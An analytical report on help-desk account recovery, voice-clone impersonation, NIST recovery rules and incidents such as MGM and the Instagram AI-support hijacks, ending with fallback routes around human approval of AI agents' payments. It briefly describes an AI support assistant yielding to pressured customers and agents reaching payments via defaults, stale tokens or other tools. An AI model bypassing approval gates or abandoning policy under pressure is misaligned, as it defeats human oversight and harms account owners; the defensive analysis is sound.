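Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009), in *It's no secret*, tested the questions of all four services on 65 pairs of people who knew each other. Each participant answered the questions, and the partner then tried to guess the answers for a reward. Partners whom the participants would not have trusted with their webmail password guessed 17% of the answers. CIO reports that trusted partners guessed 28% of the answers to Microsoft's Hotmail questions. Close relations may do better. Senarath, Arachchilage and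 Gupta (2017), in *Security Strength Indicator in Fallback Authentication*, describe an older study in which 86 students each nominated someone close, such as a parent or partner. The people they nominated guessed 39.5% of the answers.

Participants in Schechter and colleagues' study forgot 20% of their own answers within six months. A help desk that relied on one secret question would therefore turn away an honest caller about as often as it admitted an acquaintance posing as that caller. The researchers could also guess 13% of the answers without knowing the person, by trying other participants' five most popular answers. They caution that many participants came from the same area, which makes some answers more predictable.

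*Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) found that 40% of Google's English-speaking US users could not recall the answer to their security question when they needed it, while more than 80% succeeded with a texted code. The study had far more data than the earlier experiments, about 11 million recovery claims from 2013 according to the paper's slides. The 40% failure rate is double that of the 2009 experiment, probably because many real users had set their answers years before. Some had also given false answers. Of the users who admitted this in a survey, 37% said they did it to make their answers harder to guess, but it made them easier to guess because people chose the same false answers.

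When the answers to security questions were hard to guess, they were also hard to remember. Bursztein and Caron (2015) reported in *New Research*, a post on Google's security blog, that only 9% of users could recall their frequent flyer number, while an attacker had a 19.7% chance of guessing an English speaker's favourite food (pizza) on the first try. *Analyzing 4 Million Real-World Personal Knowledge Questions* (2015), a study of 3.9 million answers leaked from a dating website, confirmed earlier findings from private data.

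Asking more questions helps less than it seems to. Google never asked two questions at once, but Bursztein and Caron calculated what would happen if it did.

| Question | Owners who recall the answer | Attackers who guess it in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 79% | 6.9% |
| Father's middle name | 74% | 14.6% |
| Both together | 59% | 1% |

The last row is roughly the product of the first two, which matches the assumption that success on one question is independent of success on the other. That assumption is reasonable for an attacker who guesses. But a caller who has found Hanna's relatives on a family-history website probably knows both answers. The second question hardly hinders him, and it still locks out about a quarter of the owners who passed the first.

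Experiments on guessing understate what the callers in the case reports can do, because those callers collected their answers in advance. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) instead studied thieves who had stolen information. The researchers matched lists of stolen passwords with Google's login records from early 2018. When a login looked suspicious, Google's software asked for further proof, and they counted who supplied it. Their data include 50,867 such requests to phishers, who had obtained the password through a fake website or message.

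| What Google asked for | Correct answers from owners | Correct answers from phishers |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number on the account | 96% | 92% |
| Place of the last login | 88% | 92% |
| Recovery email address | 83% | 70% |
| Answer to a security question | 78% | 22% |

The percentages leave out people who gave up or chose a different check. Phishers knew where the owner had last logged in at least as well as the owner did. Ten of the sites in Amft and colleagues' audit had restored access based on facts about the account, in some cases the usual login location. A login-location check would have stopped almost none of these phishers.

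The security question looks much better here than in the earlier experiments, but Doerfler and colleagues think phishers lacked the answers because their victims could not remember them and so could not type them into the fake page. Including people who gave up or went elsewhere, only 37% of owners passed the question, compared with 7% of phishers.

The two columns come from different groups. The owners were logging in from a familiar device or network during an experiment that let them skip the check, while the phishers mostly faced these questions on accounts without a registered phone. So a four-point gap between the columns means little, but a 56-point gap is real.

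Checks that depended on a device did much better. A prompt on the owner's phone stopped 99% of the phishing attempts, and a texted code stopped 96%. In a much smaller sample of attacks aimed at particular people, the prompt stopped 90% and the code 76%. Hanna cannot receive the prompt because her phone is in a taxi.

### How the caller sounds and looks

Until recently, an impostor who phoned a help desk had to use his own voice. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 US residents with a cheap commercial service and played the clones to 604 listeners.

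About half the listeners heard two clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not tell them that any of the voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same" for every pair that really came from one person, for 11% of the pairs from two people with similar voices, and for 83% of the pairs in which one clip was a clone of the other speaker. Someone who knows an employee's voice will therefore probably notice a stranger who merely sounds similar, but miss a clone.

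The other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They were right about 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%. Suppose all ten impostors among the 10,000 yearly callers in the earlier help-desk example used cloned voices. If staff judged voices as accurately as these listeners, they would wrongly suspect about 3,260 honest employees a year and believe about four of the impostors.

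No help desk would tolerate that many false alarms, so in practice its workers would believe nearly everyone. Participants in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* knew that some voices were fake, but still had a consistent bias towards labelling cloned voices as human.

A worker's confidence does not help much either. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked 172 people aged 18 to 30 to classify 40 photographs of faces and 40 short voice clips, half of each set artificial, and to rate their confidence each time. Participants did better than chance on both. Their confidence tracked their accuracy for faces but not for voices, so a worker who is sure that a voice is genuine may be no more likely to be right than one who hesitates. The study also found no sign that people who were good at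 spotting fake faces were good at spotting fake voices, so a firm could not assume that staff who did well on a test with photographs would do well on the phone.

A short course may not be enough to teach people to recognize AI-generated speech. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI-generated speech but did not make them better at telling it from real speech. The researchers hope that longer or better-targeted training could use that difference in brain response.

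A help-desk worker may judge a caller's voice more accurately in conversation than listeners judged these clips. Barrington and colleagues' clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners judged longer clips and unscripted clips more accurately. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, although neither length nor script had a statistically significant effect when the researchers analysed the two together. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. But their listeners only had to attend to the voice, and the researchers expect people in ordinary situations to be easier to fool.

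All of these listeners were also judging strangers. Hanna is a stranger to an agent at an outside contractor too. A colleague who has worked beside her for years might notice that a clone of her voice gets her rhythm or her jokes wrong, but none of these experiments tested colleagues.

There is less evidence on video, and it is older. Barrington and colleagues review studies in which viewers did no better than chance at telling photographs of real faces from AI-generated ones, and only slightly better than chance at judging some videos of people talking. In a 2024 study of political speeches, viewers were right at least 80% of the time, but politicians are unusually familiar to viewers. These experiments used recordings, whereas Okta's advice to check callers visually involves a live call, in which the worker can ask the caller to do something and a forger has to respond in real time. The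 live exchange should help the worker, while improvements in forgers' tools since most of these studies should help the forger, and it would be unwise to rely on either effect.

Software is not yet a dependable substitute. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* reports that the automatic speaker-identification systems in forensic laboratories perform substantially worse on cloned voices, and that reliable detection remains largely unsolved. Barrington and colleagues add that the better detection tools usually analyse a recording after the call, which is too late if the worker has already reset the account. Given these limits, NIST's ban on automated voice comparison at login looks sensible.

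### Whether someone else will vouch

A help-desk worker who cannot tell whether a caller is genuine can ask someone who knows the employee, and Okta suggested that a line manager approve each reset. Schechter, Egelman and Reeder tested a similar arrangement among friends in *It's Not What You Know, But Who You Know* (2009). Hotmail users named four trustees, and a locked-out user needed recovery codes from three of them. Trustees got the codes from what looked like a working Microsoft service, which warned them not to respond to requests by email or text. They did not know that they were in a study or that the codes were useless. Because they thought they were protecting a friend's account, the experiment was closer to a real reset than a listening test is.

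Recovery through trustees worked well for account owners who tried it. Of 19 who tried to reach their trustees, 17 obtained all three codes, eight of them in under 100 minutes. However, the researchers had invited 43 people, and most of the rest never opened the instructions, did not reply or gave up. Of the 18 who obtained at least two codes, 13 had to look up who their trustees were.

The researchers then tried to get codes by posing as the account owner. In one experiment, they emailed trustees from a newly created account in the owner's name. Of the 89 trustees with results, four gave away a code, 52 contacted the owner by some other means and 33 apparently did nothing. The researchers estimate from these rates that an attacker who needed three codes would succeed about 0.02% of the time, because a trustee would usually warn the owner first.

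Phone calls from people close to the owner did far better. Nine pairs, nearly all couples or old friends, phoned each other's trustees, and 19 of the 42 calls (45%) produced a code. Callers who knew the trustee succeeded in 14 of 25 calls and the others in five of 17, though the sample is too small to establish that difference. The researchers regard the overall figure as an upper bound because the callers knew their targets so well. However, the callers were amateurs who had only just learned how the system worked, and a practised impostor who knew the target less well might partly make up for it by being more persuasive.

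Requiring several people to agree lowers an attacker's chance of success, even if each person gives in 45% of the time. If four trustees decide independently at that rate and nobody raises the alarm, an attacker who needs one code succeeds about 91% of the time, and one who needs three succeeds about 24% of the time. A help desk where any worker can complete a reset alone resembles the one-code arrangement.

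Warnings to the account owner matter as much as the number of approvals. More than half of the trustees who received the forged email contacted the real owner, partly because they knew how to. A help-desk worker who doubts a caller often has only the phone number on file to check with, and if the request is genuine, that number belongs to the phone the employee has lost.

### When software decides

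The checks that Doerfler and colleagues studied involved no human judgment. Google's software chose the strongest check that the real owner should be able to pass, and someone who failed it could not switch to a weaker kind. By contrast, staff at the mobile carriers in Lee and colleagues' test calls let callers who had failed one check try another. Google's strictness also hindered legitimate users. Overall, 52% of them failed the check they were given, although 97% got into their account within a short time.

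An AI support assistant like Instagram's can also fail by departing from written company policy that it understands when a customer presses hard enough. A company can measure how often this happens by having testers make improper requests, but it needs many of them. If the assistant refuses all of 100 improper requests, the company can be 95% confident only that the assistant would grant fewer than about three in 100. To show with the same confidence that the assistant would grant fewer than one in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 refusals in a row.

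The stricter figure is the relevant one because an attacker may be able to try 1,000 accounts. A company can run several thousand test conversations with a program at little cost and repeat them whenever it changes the model or the instructions. But the tests cover only the kinds of pressure that the testers thought of. They also don't detect a missing check elsewhere in the system, the flaw Meta blamed for the Instagram break-ins.

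### A clerk with a queue

Hanna's help-desk worker has a queue of callers and the authority to reset any of their accounts. Suppose he judges voices as the volunteers did and accepts a caller who knows Hanna's phone number and sounds like her. Phishers in Google's data knew the phone number 92% of the time, and Barrington and colleagues' median listener accepted a voice clone 83% of the time. If the two checks are independent, an impostor with a clone would pass both about 76% of the time. Out of ten such impostors a year, seven or eight would get in, compared with one every two years under the lenient check imagined earlier. An impostor without a clone who merely sounds similar would pass about 10% of the time. Hanna herself would pass about 96% of the time, based on the results for account owners in the same experiments.

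These are rough figures from two studies of different people. The worker may have information that the volunteers lacked, such as that the call comes from an unfamiliar number or that Hanna logged in from her desk ten minutes ago. But other differences from the laboratory would make him do worse. The listeners behind the 83% figure heard the two voices back to back, but the worker has to compare the caller's voice with his memory of Hanna's, if he has ever heard it. He also has to finish the call, and the caller may be rude or close to tears.

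The larger difference is that the experiments tested whether the evidence could separate owners from impostors, while the worst results from real support staff came from workers who did not insist on the evidence at all. Lee and colleagues' callers obtained 39 of the 50 SIM changes they asked for, a higher success rate than any group of impostors in the trustee experiments. The laboratory rates therefore come closer to describing a worker who follows the procedure every time.

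A firm can test its own help desk by having trusted people place test calls, with management's consent and without punishing the workers who fall for them. The arithmetic is the same as for testing a program, but each call takes a person's time. If workers refuse 20 test callers in a row, the firm can be 95% confident that an impostor of that kind would succeed less than about 14% of the time. Showing that the rate is below the 1 in 50 assumed for Hanna's help desk takes about 150 refusals in a row. At a desk that receives ten fraudulent calls a year, adding 150 test calls would also make a worker 16 times as likely to get a caller who is lying about who they are.

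## What standards require of account recovery, tested against the cases

A firm can spare its help-desk workers from judging voices and faces by deciding in advance what proof is enough for a reset. Section 4.2 of NIST's login standard, by Temoshok and colleagues, sets such rules. The final version dates from July 2025, after drafts in December 2022 and August 2024, so only the first draft was available when MGM was attacked in September 2023. NIST wrote the standard for US government systems, and it is voluntary for other organisations such as MGM and Meta, but it is useful for judging whether stricter rules would have stopped their attackers.

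### The four recovery methods

NIST recognises four methods of recovery, and a service must support at least one.

| Method | How it works | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | The service gives the user a random code in advance, to print or write down | At least 64 random bits; works once, then the service issues another |
| Issued recovery code | The service sends a new code to an address the user has registered | At least six digits; valid for 10 minutes by text or phone call, 24 hours by email, 21 days by post within the contiguous US |
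| Recovery contact | The service sends a code to someone the user trusts, who passes it on | As for issued codes, with up to 24 hours more |
| Repeated identity proofing | The user proves their identity again | Only if the service identified the user originally, and to the same standard |

A saved code has to be much longer than an issued one because it may be kept for years. Sixty-four random bits allow about 18 quintillion different codes, and a program trying a billion a second would take nearly 300 years on average to find the right one. Six digits allow only a million codes, which is enough only because the code soon expires and the service must limit wrong guesses. A mailed code also creates a hold period, since nobody can finish the recovery until the letter arrives.

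Personal facts, such as a date of birth or an employee number, are not among the account recovery methods NIST accepts. A service may check details from the original identity proofing when someone reports a lost authenticator, but that report only disables a login. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found that callers posing as employees could supply the usernames, employee numbers and other details that help desks asked for. The callers often asked the worker to repeat a question and paused for a long time before answering, probably to look through notes. A worker might treat such pauses as a warning sign, although an honest employee who has just lost her phone may also hesitate.

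### How much proof a recovery takes

The proof NIST requires for account recovery depends on the strongest login the account supports. For AAL3 accounts, it also depends on how thoroughly the service identified the owner, which NIST grades in three identity assurance levels, IAL1 to IAL3. At IAL3, the owner has attended a supervised session in person and the service has recorded a biometric.

| Strongest login | Proof required for recovery |
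|---|---|
| AAL1 | One saved or issued code, or one from a recovery contact |
| AAL2 | Two codes by different methods, or one code plus a remaining authenticator, or repeated identity proofing |
| AAL3, owner identified at IAL1 or IAL2 | The same as for AAL2 |
| AAL3, owner identified at IAL3 | A match with the biometric recorded in person |

Suppose Hanna's account is at AAL2 and she remembers her password after losing her phone. She also needs one recovery code, which could go to her private email address. If she has forgotten the password too, one code by email and another by text would not be enough, because both are issued codes. She would need a saved code, a recovery contact or her passport.

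A website can meet NIST's AAL2 requirement for account recovery and still let in a thief who has the password and the mailbox. In Amft and colleagues' audit, a website that emailed the researchers a code and accepted it together with the password would have met the requirement. The sites that switched off MFA after one message, without asking for any proof, would have failed.

Recovery contacts have a similar weakness. NIST accepts a code from one contact together with the password, whereas Schechter and colleagues required codes from three trustees. Nearly half of the phone calls in their experiment produced a code, so an estranged partner who knows the password could have a good chance of recovering the account with a single call.

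NIST requires services to notify the account owner after every recovery and explain how to dispute it. The notice must go to every email address, phone number or app that the owner has registered for notifications. If the only one registered is the one that received the recovery code, the service must also write to any postal address on the account. The letter protects an owner whose email account a thief controls, but many websites don't have their users' postal addresses. NIST requires services to support at least two notification addresses but only recommends that they encourage users to register more than one.

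### Adding an authenticator without recovery

A user who can still log in can add an authenticator without going through recovery. NIST's binding rule requires the user to log in at the account's highest assurance level or the new authenticator's, whichever is lower, so this step is no better protected than the existing login.

If Hanna's account has only a password, that password is enough to add a security key, and a thief who has the password could add one before she does. If her account supports AAL2, an AAL2 login is enough to add a key for the stronger AAL3 login.

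Replacing a forgotten password also counts as binding if the user can still log in with something else. The 18 websites in Wang and colleagues' audit that reset passwords by email alone on accounts with MFA would therefore fall short. But NIST is unclear about how many authenticators the user must still have. A note in the section on recovery mentions "one or more other authenticators", which suggests that a phone alone might be enough to set a new password. Elsewhere, Temoshok and colleagues warn that one factor must never be enough to obtain another, because someone who stole the phone could then get the password too.

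The binding rule doesn't protect an account when an attacker tricks its user into logging in on the attacker's behalf, as in the passkey calls that Okta documented. NIST limits this risk for users who add a second device by typing in a code from the first. The code must work only once and expire within ten minutes. The service must not send it by email and must explain how to undo a mistaken binding.

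### Two gaps in the recovery rules

A civil servant might log in with a smart card and PIN, at AAL3, after his employer identified him at IAL2. If he loses the card and his account also has a password, he can recover the account with the password and a texted code. Büttner and Gruschka's scoring follows the easiest route into an account, so his would drop from high to medium. An attacker who cannot copy the card has good reason to target the phone number instead.

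This gap probably exists because a service that never recorded a biometric in person has nothing to compare a face with. NIST partly compensates by requiring a letter to the owner's postal address after any AAL3 recovery. But the callers at Company F took over three accounts within two or three hours, and a letter takes days to arrive. An employer could close the gap by giving everyone at AAL3 a spare card, or by replacing lost cards only in person.

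NIST gives no AAL3 recovery rule for accounts whose owner the service never identified, such as a private email account with two security keys. Read literally, its guidelines require only the general minimum of one code, which would make such an account easier to recover than one at AAL2. This is probably a drafting oversight.

The other gap is that NIST sets no minimum strength for an "application-specific method", such as a conversation with a support agent. A service may offer such a method in addition to the four recovery methods once it has analysed and documented the risk. It is also unclear how this permission fits with the table above. It could mean that an agent may handle the recovery of an AAL2 account but must still collect the codes or repeat the identity proofing, or that the conversation can replace those steps. The first reading fits the text better, because the AAL2 rule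 says that the service "shall require" one of three listed kinds of proof, and a conversation is not one of them.

In an advisory passage, Temoshok and colleagues call account recovery the weak point of many login systems. They blame the cost of call centres for insecure backup methods and say that human assistance brings a risk of social engineering.

### The MGM call under NIST's rules

According to press accounts of the MGM attack, a caller who had researched an employee online persuaded the help desk to reset the employee's password. On the strict reading of the AAL2 recovery rule, the help-desk worker would have had to refuse him, however plausible he sounded, because nothing he could learn online would count as a recovery code, an authenticator or identity proofing.

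The wider campaign that Okta described is harder for the rule to stop, because some callers, Okta believed, already had the administrators' passwords. CISA and its partner agencies also report that Scattered Spider sometimes buys employees' login details from criminal marketplaces and uses SIM swaps. A password counts as one authenticator, so a caller who has it needs only one code. If the help desk sends codes by text, a SIM swap supplies it. If SIM swaps succeeded as often as they did for Lee and colleagues' assistants, the rule would stop only about one in five callers who already had the password. An employer could close this route and still follow the standard by accepting saved codes but not texted ones.

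On the loose reading, MGM could have complied by assessing the risk of its help-desk questions and writing them down, and even the caller with nothing but online research might have got through. Nobody outside the company knows what the worker asked, so outsiders can't tell whether the procedure was weak or the worker ignored it.

The notification rule applies on either reading. According to ALPHV, the intruders were in the network for a weekend before they started encrypting machines. A text message to the employee's own phone on the Friday, with a number to call, might have warned MGM in time, unless the attacker had already taken over that phone number or moved on to other accounts.

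### The Instagram resets under NIST's rules

The 20,225 accounts Meta counted all lacked MFA, so the AAL1 rule applies. It allows recovery with a single emailed code, but the code must go to a recovery address that the owner registered earlier. Meta's tool sent reset links to addresses with no connection to the account, so following this requirement would have stopped those resets.

When a user registers a new recovery address, NIST tells the service to send a code there and ask the user to repeat it. Meta's assistant did almost exactly this, according to the press reports. But NIST's step is for a subscriber, its term for the account's owner, and the assistant was dealing with a claimant, someone who has not yet proved that the account is theirs. Developers could copy the step correctly and still recreate the fault by running it for someone who has not logged in.

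Meta evidently meant to check the address, so a written rule requiring the check would have added little by itself. But the standard also requires companies to notify the account owner of every recovery, so that an improper one can still be caught when a check fails. If Meta had done this and given owners someone to report problems to, their objections would probably have exposed the fault long before 31 May.

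For accounts with MFA, an attacker still needed a remaining authenticator as well as the emailed link, the combination NIST requires at AAL2. If hijackers did use the tool to take the MFA-protected account that Android Authority described, the tool failed the AAL2 rule too.

Weak recovery on a social media account can also weaken accounts elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) lists the data that the hijackers could have seen, including phone numbers, dates of birth and private messages, although Meta has no evidence of what they viewed. If a help desk accepts a date of birth as proof of identity, an attacker who hijacks an employee's Instagram account could use the date found there to impersonate the employee.

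### What governments and security firms advise

Ellison and Whitehouse's *Incidents impacting retailers*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 4 May 2025, advises organisations to review how help desks authenticate staff before resetting passwords, especially for accounts with special privileges. It also recommends MFA everywhere, closer monitoring of suspicious logins and checks on administrators' accounts. It does not specify how the help desk should check identity, but mentions that the NCSC had separately given the retail sector more specific guidance.

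Mandiant's guidance is much more specific. *Defending Against UNC3944* (2025) asks for at least a positive identification, for example on camera or in person, before any change to a privileged account. UNC3944 is Mandiant's name for a group that overlaps with Scattered Spider. *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) responds to different attackers and goes further. It asks the caller to hold a government identity card beside their face on a live video call, and the help-desk worker to match the name with company records. The employee's known manager must approve the reset through a separate channel. The worker must also call the employee back on a number the company already holds, and send anyone who cannot join a video call to another strong check, such as an office visit.

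Mandiant offers the identity checks as a temporary measure for periods of heightened risk. Each check can fail, and each hinders some honest people. The same is true of the hold periods and recovery contacts that some services use.

| Check | How an impostor might still pass | Whom it hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back to the number on file | By taking over the number first | Anyone who has lost their phone |
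| Video call with an identity card | With a forged card or generated video | Anyone who has also lost their wallet |
| Manager's approval | By deceiving the manager | Anyone whose manager is away |
| Visit in person | With a forged card, if nobody there knows the employee | Remote staff |
| Hold period with a warning | If the owner misses the warning | Anyone who cannot work in the meantime |
| Recovery contact | By persuading the contact to pass on the code | Anyone whose contacts do not answer |

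Hanna would fail the call-back because her phone is in a taxi, so she would have to go to the office. That is reasonable for someone who works there but a serious nuisance for someone who lives 300 kilometres away.

Regular call-backs about logins may also teach staff to trust such calls. BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks* reports an NCSC warning that criminals were impersonating IT help desks as well as employees. Mandiant tells employees who are unsure of a caller to hang up and contact a support number they already know. An employee can make an exception for a call she requested a minute earlier, but should be suspicious of an unexpected one.

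### Limiting what a worker can do

Okta's *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* recommends removing front-line staff's power to reset authenticators. Once a caller has proved their identity, the worker can issue only a temporary access code. This limits the lasting damage if a worker is fooled, but an impostor could still do plenty before the code expires. The employee's own login would presumably keep working, so she would be less likely to notice an intruder than if a reset had locked her out, which makes a separate notification more important.

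Another option is to let employees reset their own passwords. TechRadar's *Avoiding service desk exploitation* argues that a help desk which cannot reset passwords is harder to manipulate, and that self-service also reduces its workload. But for emergencies, Mandiant advises restricting self-service resets, never allowing them for administrators, and sending requests through stricter manual checks. The two positions are compatible if what matters most is the proof required. An attacker cannot talk their way past a self-service page that requires a saved code and a password. A page that accepts a date of birth is worse than a help desk, because an attacker can try it thousands of times. The Instagram tool was in effect a self-service page with its main check missing.

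Whichever route a company chooses, it can also check for signs of fraud afterwards. Mandiant suggests an alert whenever the same phone or other MFA device appears on several employees' accounts. This would catch an impostor who enrols one phone for everyone he impersonates, even if every help-desk worker believed him.

### Evidence of effect

None of this advice comes with measurements of how well it works. Mandiant bases its recommendations on its experience of investigating and removing intruders, which is valuable but covers companies where the attackers got in. It gives no figures for fraudulent resets before and after a company adopted video checks or call-backs, and the NCSC gives no figures for its recommendations either.

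The best available numbers come from other settings, chiefly experiments with Google's login checks and with trustees. They support warning the account owner separately and relying on something the owner holds, though a locked-out employee often no longer has it. The evidence for manager approval is indirect, since the trustees were the owner's friends and a busy manager may approve requests without thinking.

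A check's design still gives some reason to trust or distrust it. The Stack's *Invisible to EDR hackers are gaining deep VMware persistence* quotes Mandiant as saying the core weakness is a help desk without "robust, non-transferable identity verification". Non-transferable means that the owner cannot hand the proof to someone else, even by mistake. An employee can read a recovery code aloud to a convincing caller, so three of NIST's four methods are transferable. The fourth, repeated identity proofing, is much closer to Mandiant's requirement, but it is the slowest and depends on a worker or a machine spotting a forgery. The NIST rules and Mandiant's checks therefore protect against different mistakes, and an employer could reasonably ask an administrator for both.

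### What the checks cost honest employees

Requiring callers to pass several checks stops more impostors but also refuses more honest callers. Suppose three independent checks each stop four in five impostors and wrongly refuse one honest caller in 20. Only one impostor in 125 would pass all three, but about 14% of honest callers would be refused. Those callers still need a way back in, which is why Mandiant's alternative of an office visit matters.

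The checks also take staff time. Suppose a video call with a manager's approval takes the caller and the help-desk worker ten minutes each and the manager five. For the 10,000 requests a year in the earlier example, that comes to about 4,200 hours, or roughly €167,000 at €40 an hour. If the old procedure let through one impostor every two years and the new one stopped them all, the checks would save money only if a successful impostor cost the firm more than about €330,000. If seven or eight a year were getting in, as the voice-clone experiments suggested they might, the threshold would be about €22,000. A firm that does not know how many callers are deceiving it cannot tell which figure applies.

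A one-day hold for everyone would be far more expensive. If each caller lost a day's work, the firm would lose about 10,000 working days a year, equivalent to some 45 full-time employees. That may be why Mandiant's help-desk advice does not include a hold. Some of the websites that Amft and colleagues audited made users wait up to two weeks, perhaps because shoppers can usually wait longer than office staff.

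Reserving strict checks for administrators would cut the video calls to about 80 hours a year, if administrators make 200 of the 10,000 requests. But The Stack reports that intruders can use an ordinary employee's login to search internal documents and return with a better-informed second attack. Clorox alleges a similar progression, from a first employee to one in IT security. A firm that treats ordinary accounts more leniently should limit what those accounts can read. Mandiant found that intruders look for documents about setting up accounts and registering MFA devices, and it advises companies to restrict those pages to the staff who need them.

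## Fallback routes around approval of AI agents' actions

A firm that lets an AI agent prepare payments also relies on its staff's logins to verify who is approving a payment, because the approval system identifies the approver only by the authenticator on record for her. In the earlier example, Hanna's security key protects the €30,000 supplier payment only if neither the invoice agent nor anyone exploiting it has an easier way to get the payment made.

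### Six routes beside the gate

Firms have ordinary reasons for creating each of the routes below, and many will have several.

| Route | Who can use it | What proof it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Re-enrolment after the approver loses a device | The approver, or anyone the help desk takes for her | Whatever the help desk accepts |
| Stand-in approver | A supervisor, a member of the same group, or a manager who inherits the role | The stand-in's own login |
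| Emergency override | Usually an administrator | The administrator's login, perhaps with a written reason |
| Default when nobody answers | Anyone who can wait, including the agent | None |
| Approval remembered from earlier | The agent, with the access token it already holds | None until the permission ends |
| Another account or tool with the same effect | Any agent or employee with access to it | Whatever that account or tool requires, which may be nothing |

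If an attacker can defeat the gate one time in 10,000 and each of the six routes around it one time in 100, independently, the chance that at least one of the seven lets the payment through is nearly 6%, and almost all of that comes from the six routes.

### What the specifications say about a lost approver

OAuth is the standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470; Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) added a way for a service to demand a fresh login. If the service decides that the login behind a program's access token was too weak or too long ago, it refuses the request and states the kind of login it requires and the login's maximum age in seconds. The program sends the user to the login server, which checks the user again and issues a new token recording the time and kind of login. The program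 then repeats its request with the new token.

Bertocci and Campbell leave the login itself to other standards, and acknowledge that a service can impose requirements that its users cannot meet. Hanna is in that position once she loses her key. The standard provides no way for her to proceed, so she calls the help desk.

The new token does not record when the key was bound to the account. If the help desk enrols an impostor's key at noon and he approves the payment at five past, the token shows a strong login made seconds earlier, just as it would if Hanna had touched a key she had used for three years. The check is good at catching a session left open all day, but it cannot catch a recent reset. The standard doesn't fix what the labels mean, so a firm could define its own label for logins with a long-established key, but its developers would have to think of that themselves.

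The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, has another method for getting approval from people who are not at the screen where a request arises. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), usually called CIBA, lets a program identify a user by an email address or phone number, for example. The login provider finds the user's account, chooses a channel and asks the user to approve, typically on a phone. If Hanna's account has a new phone, the request presumably goes there, and the specification defines no message telling the program about the change.

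Fernandez and colleagues suggest, among other uses, that a call-centre worker could check a caller's identity this way. That would be much better than asking for an employee number, but like a call-back, it fails for callers who have lost the device that receives the request.

Auth0's developer guide *Asynchronous Authorization* describes how AI agents can use CIBA to ask for consent. Auth0 prefers to send the request as a notification in its own phone app, and its setup instructions require the approver to have enrolled in that app beforehand. A customer can also turn on email as a second channel, although Auth0 warns that email can be vulnerable to phishing. The email links to a page where the approver still has to log in, but the audits of websites found that someone who controls the mailbox can often log in too.

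Many agents connect to outside tools through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a tool's server can require an access token and how an agent's program can get one. These rules are optional, and the protocol's developers left the workings of the login server out of scope.

The table compares these documents with Microsoft's guidance on managing AI agents.

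| Document | The approver loses a device | Someone else takes over the role | Nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth step-up (RFC 9470) | Not covered | Not covered | The service's refusal stands |
| CIBA | Not covered | Not covered | The request expires and the program may ask again |
| MCP authorization rules | Left to the login server | Not covered | Left to the login server |
| Auth0's guide | Not covered | Not covered | As in CIBA, on which it builds |
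| Microsoft's guide | Not covered | The manager of a departed sponsor takes over | Access lapses unless the sponsor asks for an extension |

Each omission is defensible, since a standard for passing login information between programs can leave recovery to a standard for logins. NIST's rules would fill much of the gap. But a developer can build an approval gate from the first four documents without learning that it depends on the help desk, and the help desk may not know that Hanna's key now releases payments.

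### When someone else approves

Hanna will sometimes be on holiday, so her firm needs a second person who can approve payments. An Auth0 (2025) tutorial shows how an agent can get approval from someone other than its user, such as a supervisor. In its example, an agent at a zoo needs a coordinator's approval for an emergency protocol. The coordinator proves their identity on their own device, so a stand-in's login can be as strong as the usual approver's. The weak point is the list of permitted stand-ins, because anyone who can edit it can choose the approver.

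Microsoft's business login service, Entra, gives AI agents their own identities. Microsoft says each agent should have a sponsor who is accountable for its purpose and access. The sponsor helps decide what the agent can reach but does not approve individual payments. According to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*, only an administrator of agent identities or an owner, meaning someone responsible for the agent's technical upkeep, can change the sponsor. An impostor who obtained a reset for the owner's account could therefore appoint himself sponsor, and the real sponsor's login would still work.

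Microsoft also allows a program to be an owner, so that a managing service can change or delete agents without a person's involvement. Since owners can add and replace sponsors, that service may be able to change who is accountable for an agent, though this doesn't mean an agent can pick its own sponsor. A firm should still check which programs are owners, because nobody has to persuade a person to make a change if a program can make it.

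Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when a sponsor leaves the firm. The main guide describes an automatic transfer of sponsorship to the sponsor's manager, while a page on Microsoft workflows lists the transfer as a task that an administrator adds. The task may be meant for sponsors who change jobs within the firm, but the page offers it for departures too. According to Microsoft's deployment guidance, the transfer still happens without such workflows, but nobody gets an alert. The agent keeps its permissions, and the manager may not know they are responsible for it.

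If the gate works the same way, the manager may first learn of his role when an agent he has never heard of asks him to approve a payment. He might refuse because the request looks odd, or approve because he assumes someone had a reason to send it to him. Either way, he knows far less than Hanna about which suppliers the firm uses.

A firm can avoid depending on one person by making a group the sponsor, which gives every direct member a sponsor's rights. If the firm does the same for payments, any member of the group can approve one. In a group of eight where each member would wrongly approve a given request 2% of the time, an agent or outsider who can ask all eight has about a 15% chance of getting at least one approval, assuming the members decide independently. A group whose members talk to each other could do better than one person, provided that one member's refusal binds the rest.

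### Emergencies

Suppose a supplier will stop deliveries on Saturday unless the firm pays on Friday evening, and Hanna is in hospital. Some firms will have an override for such cases, but they have to design it themselves because none of the three specifications provides one.

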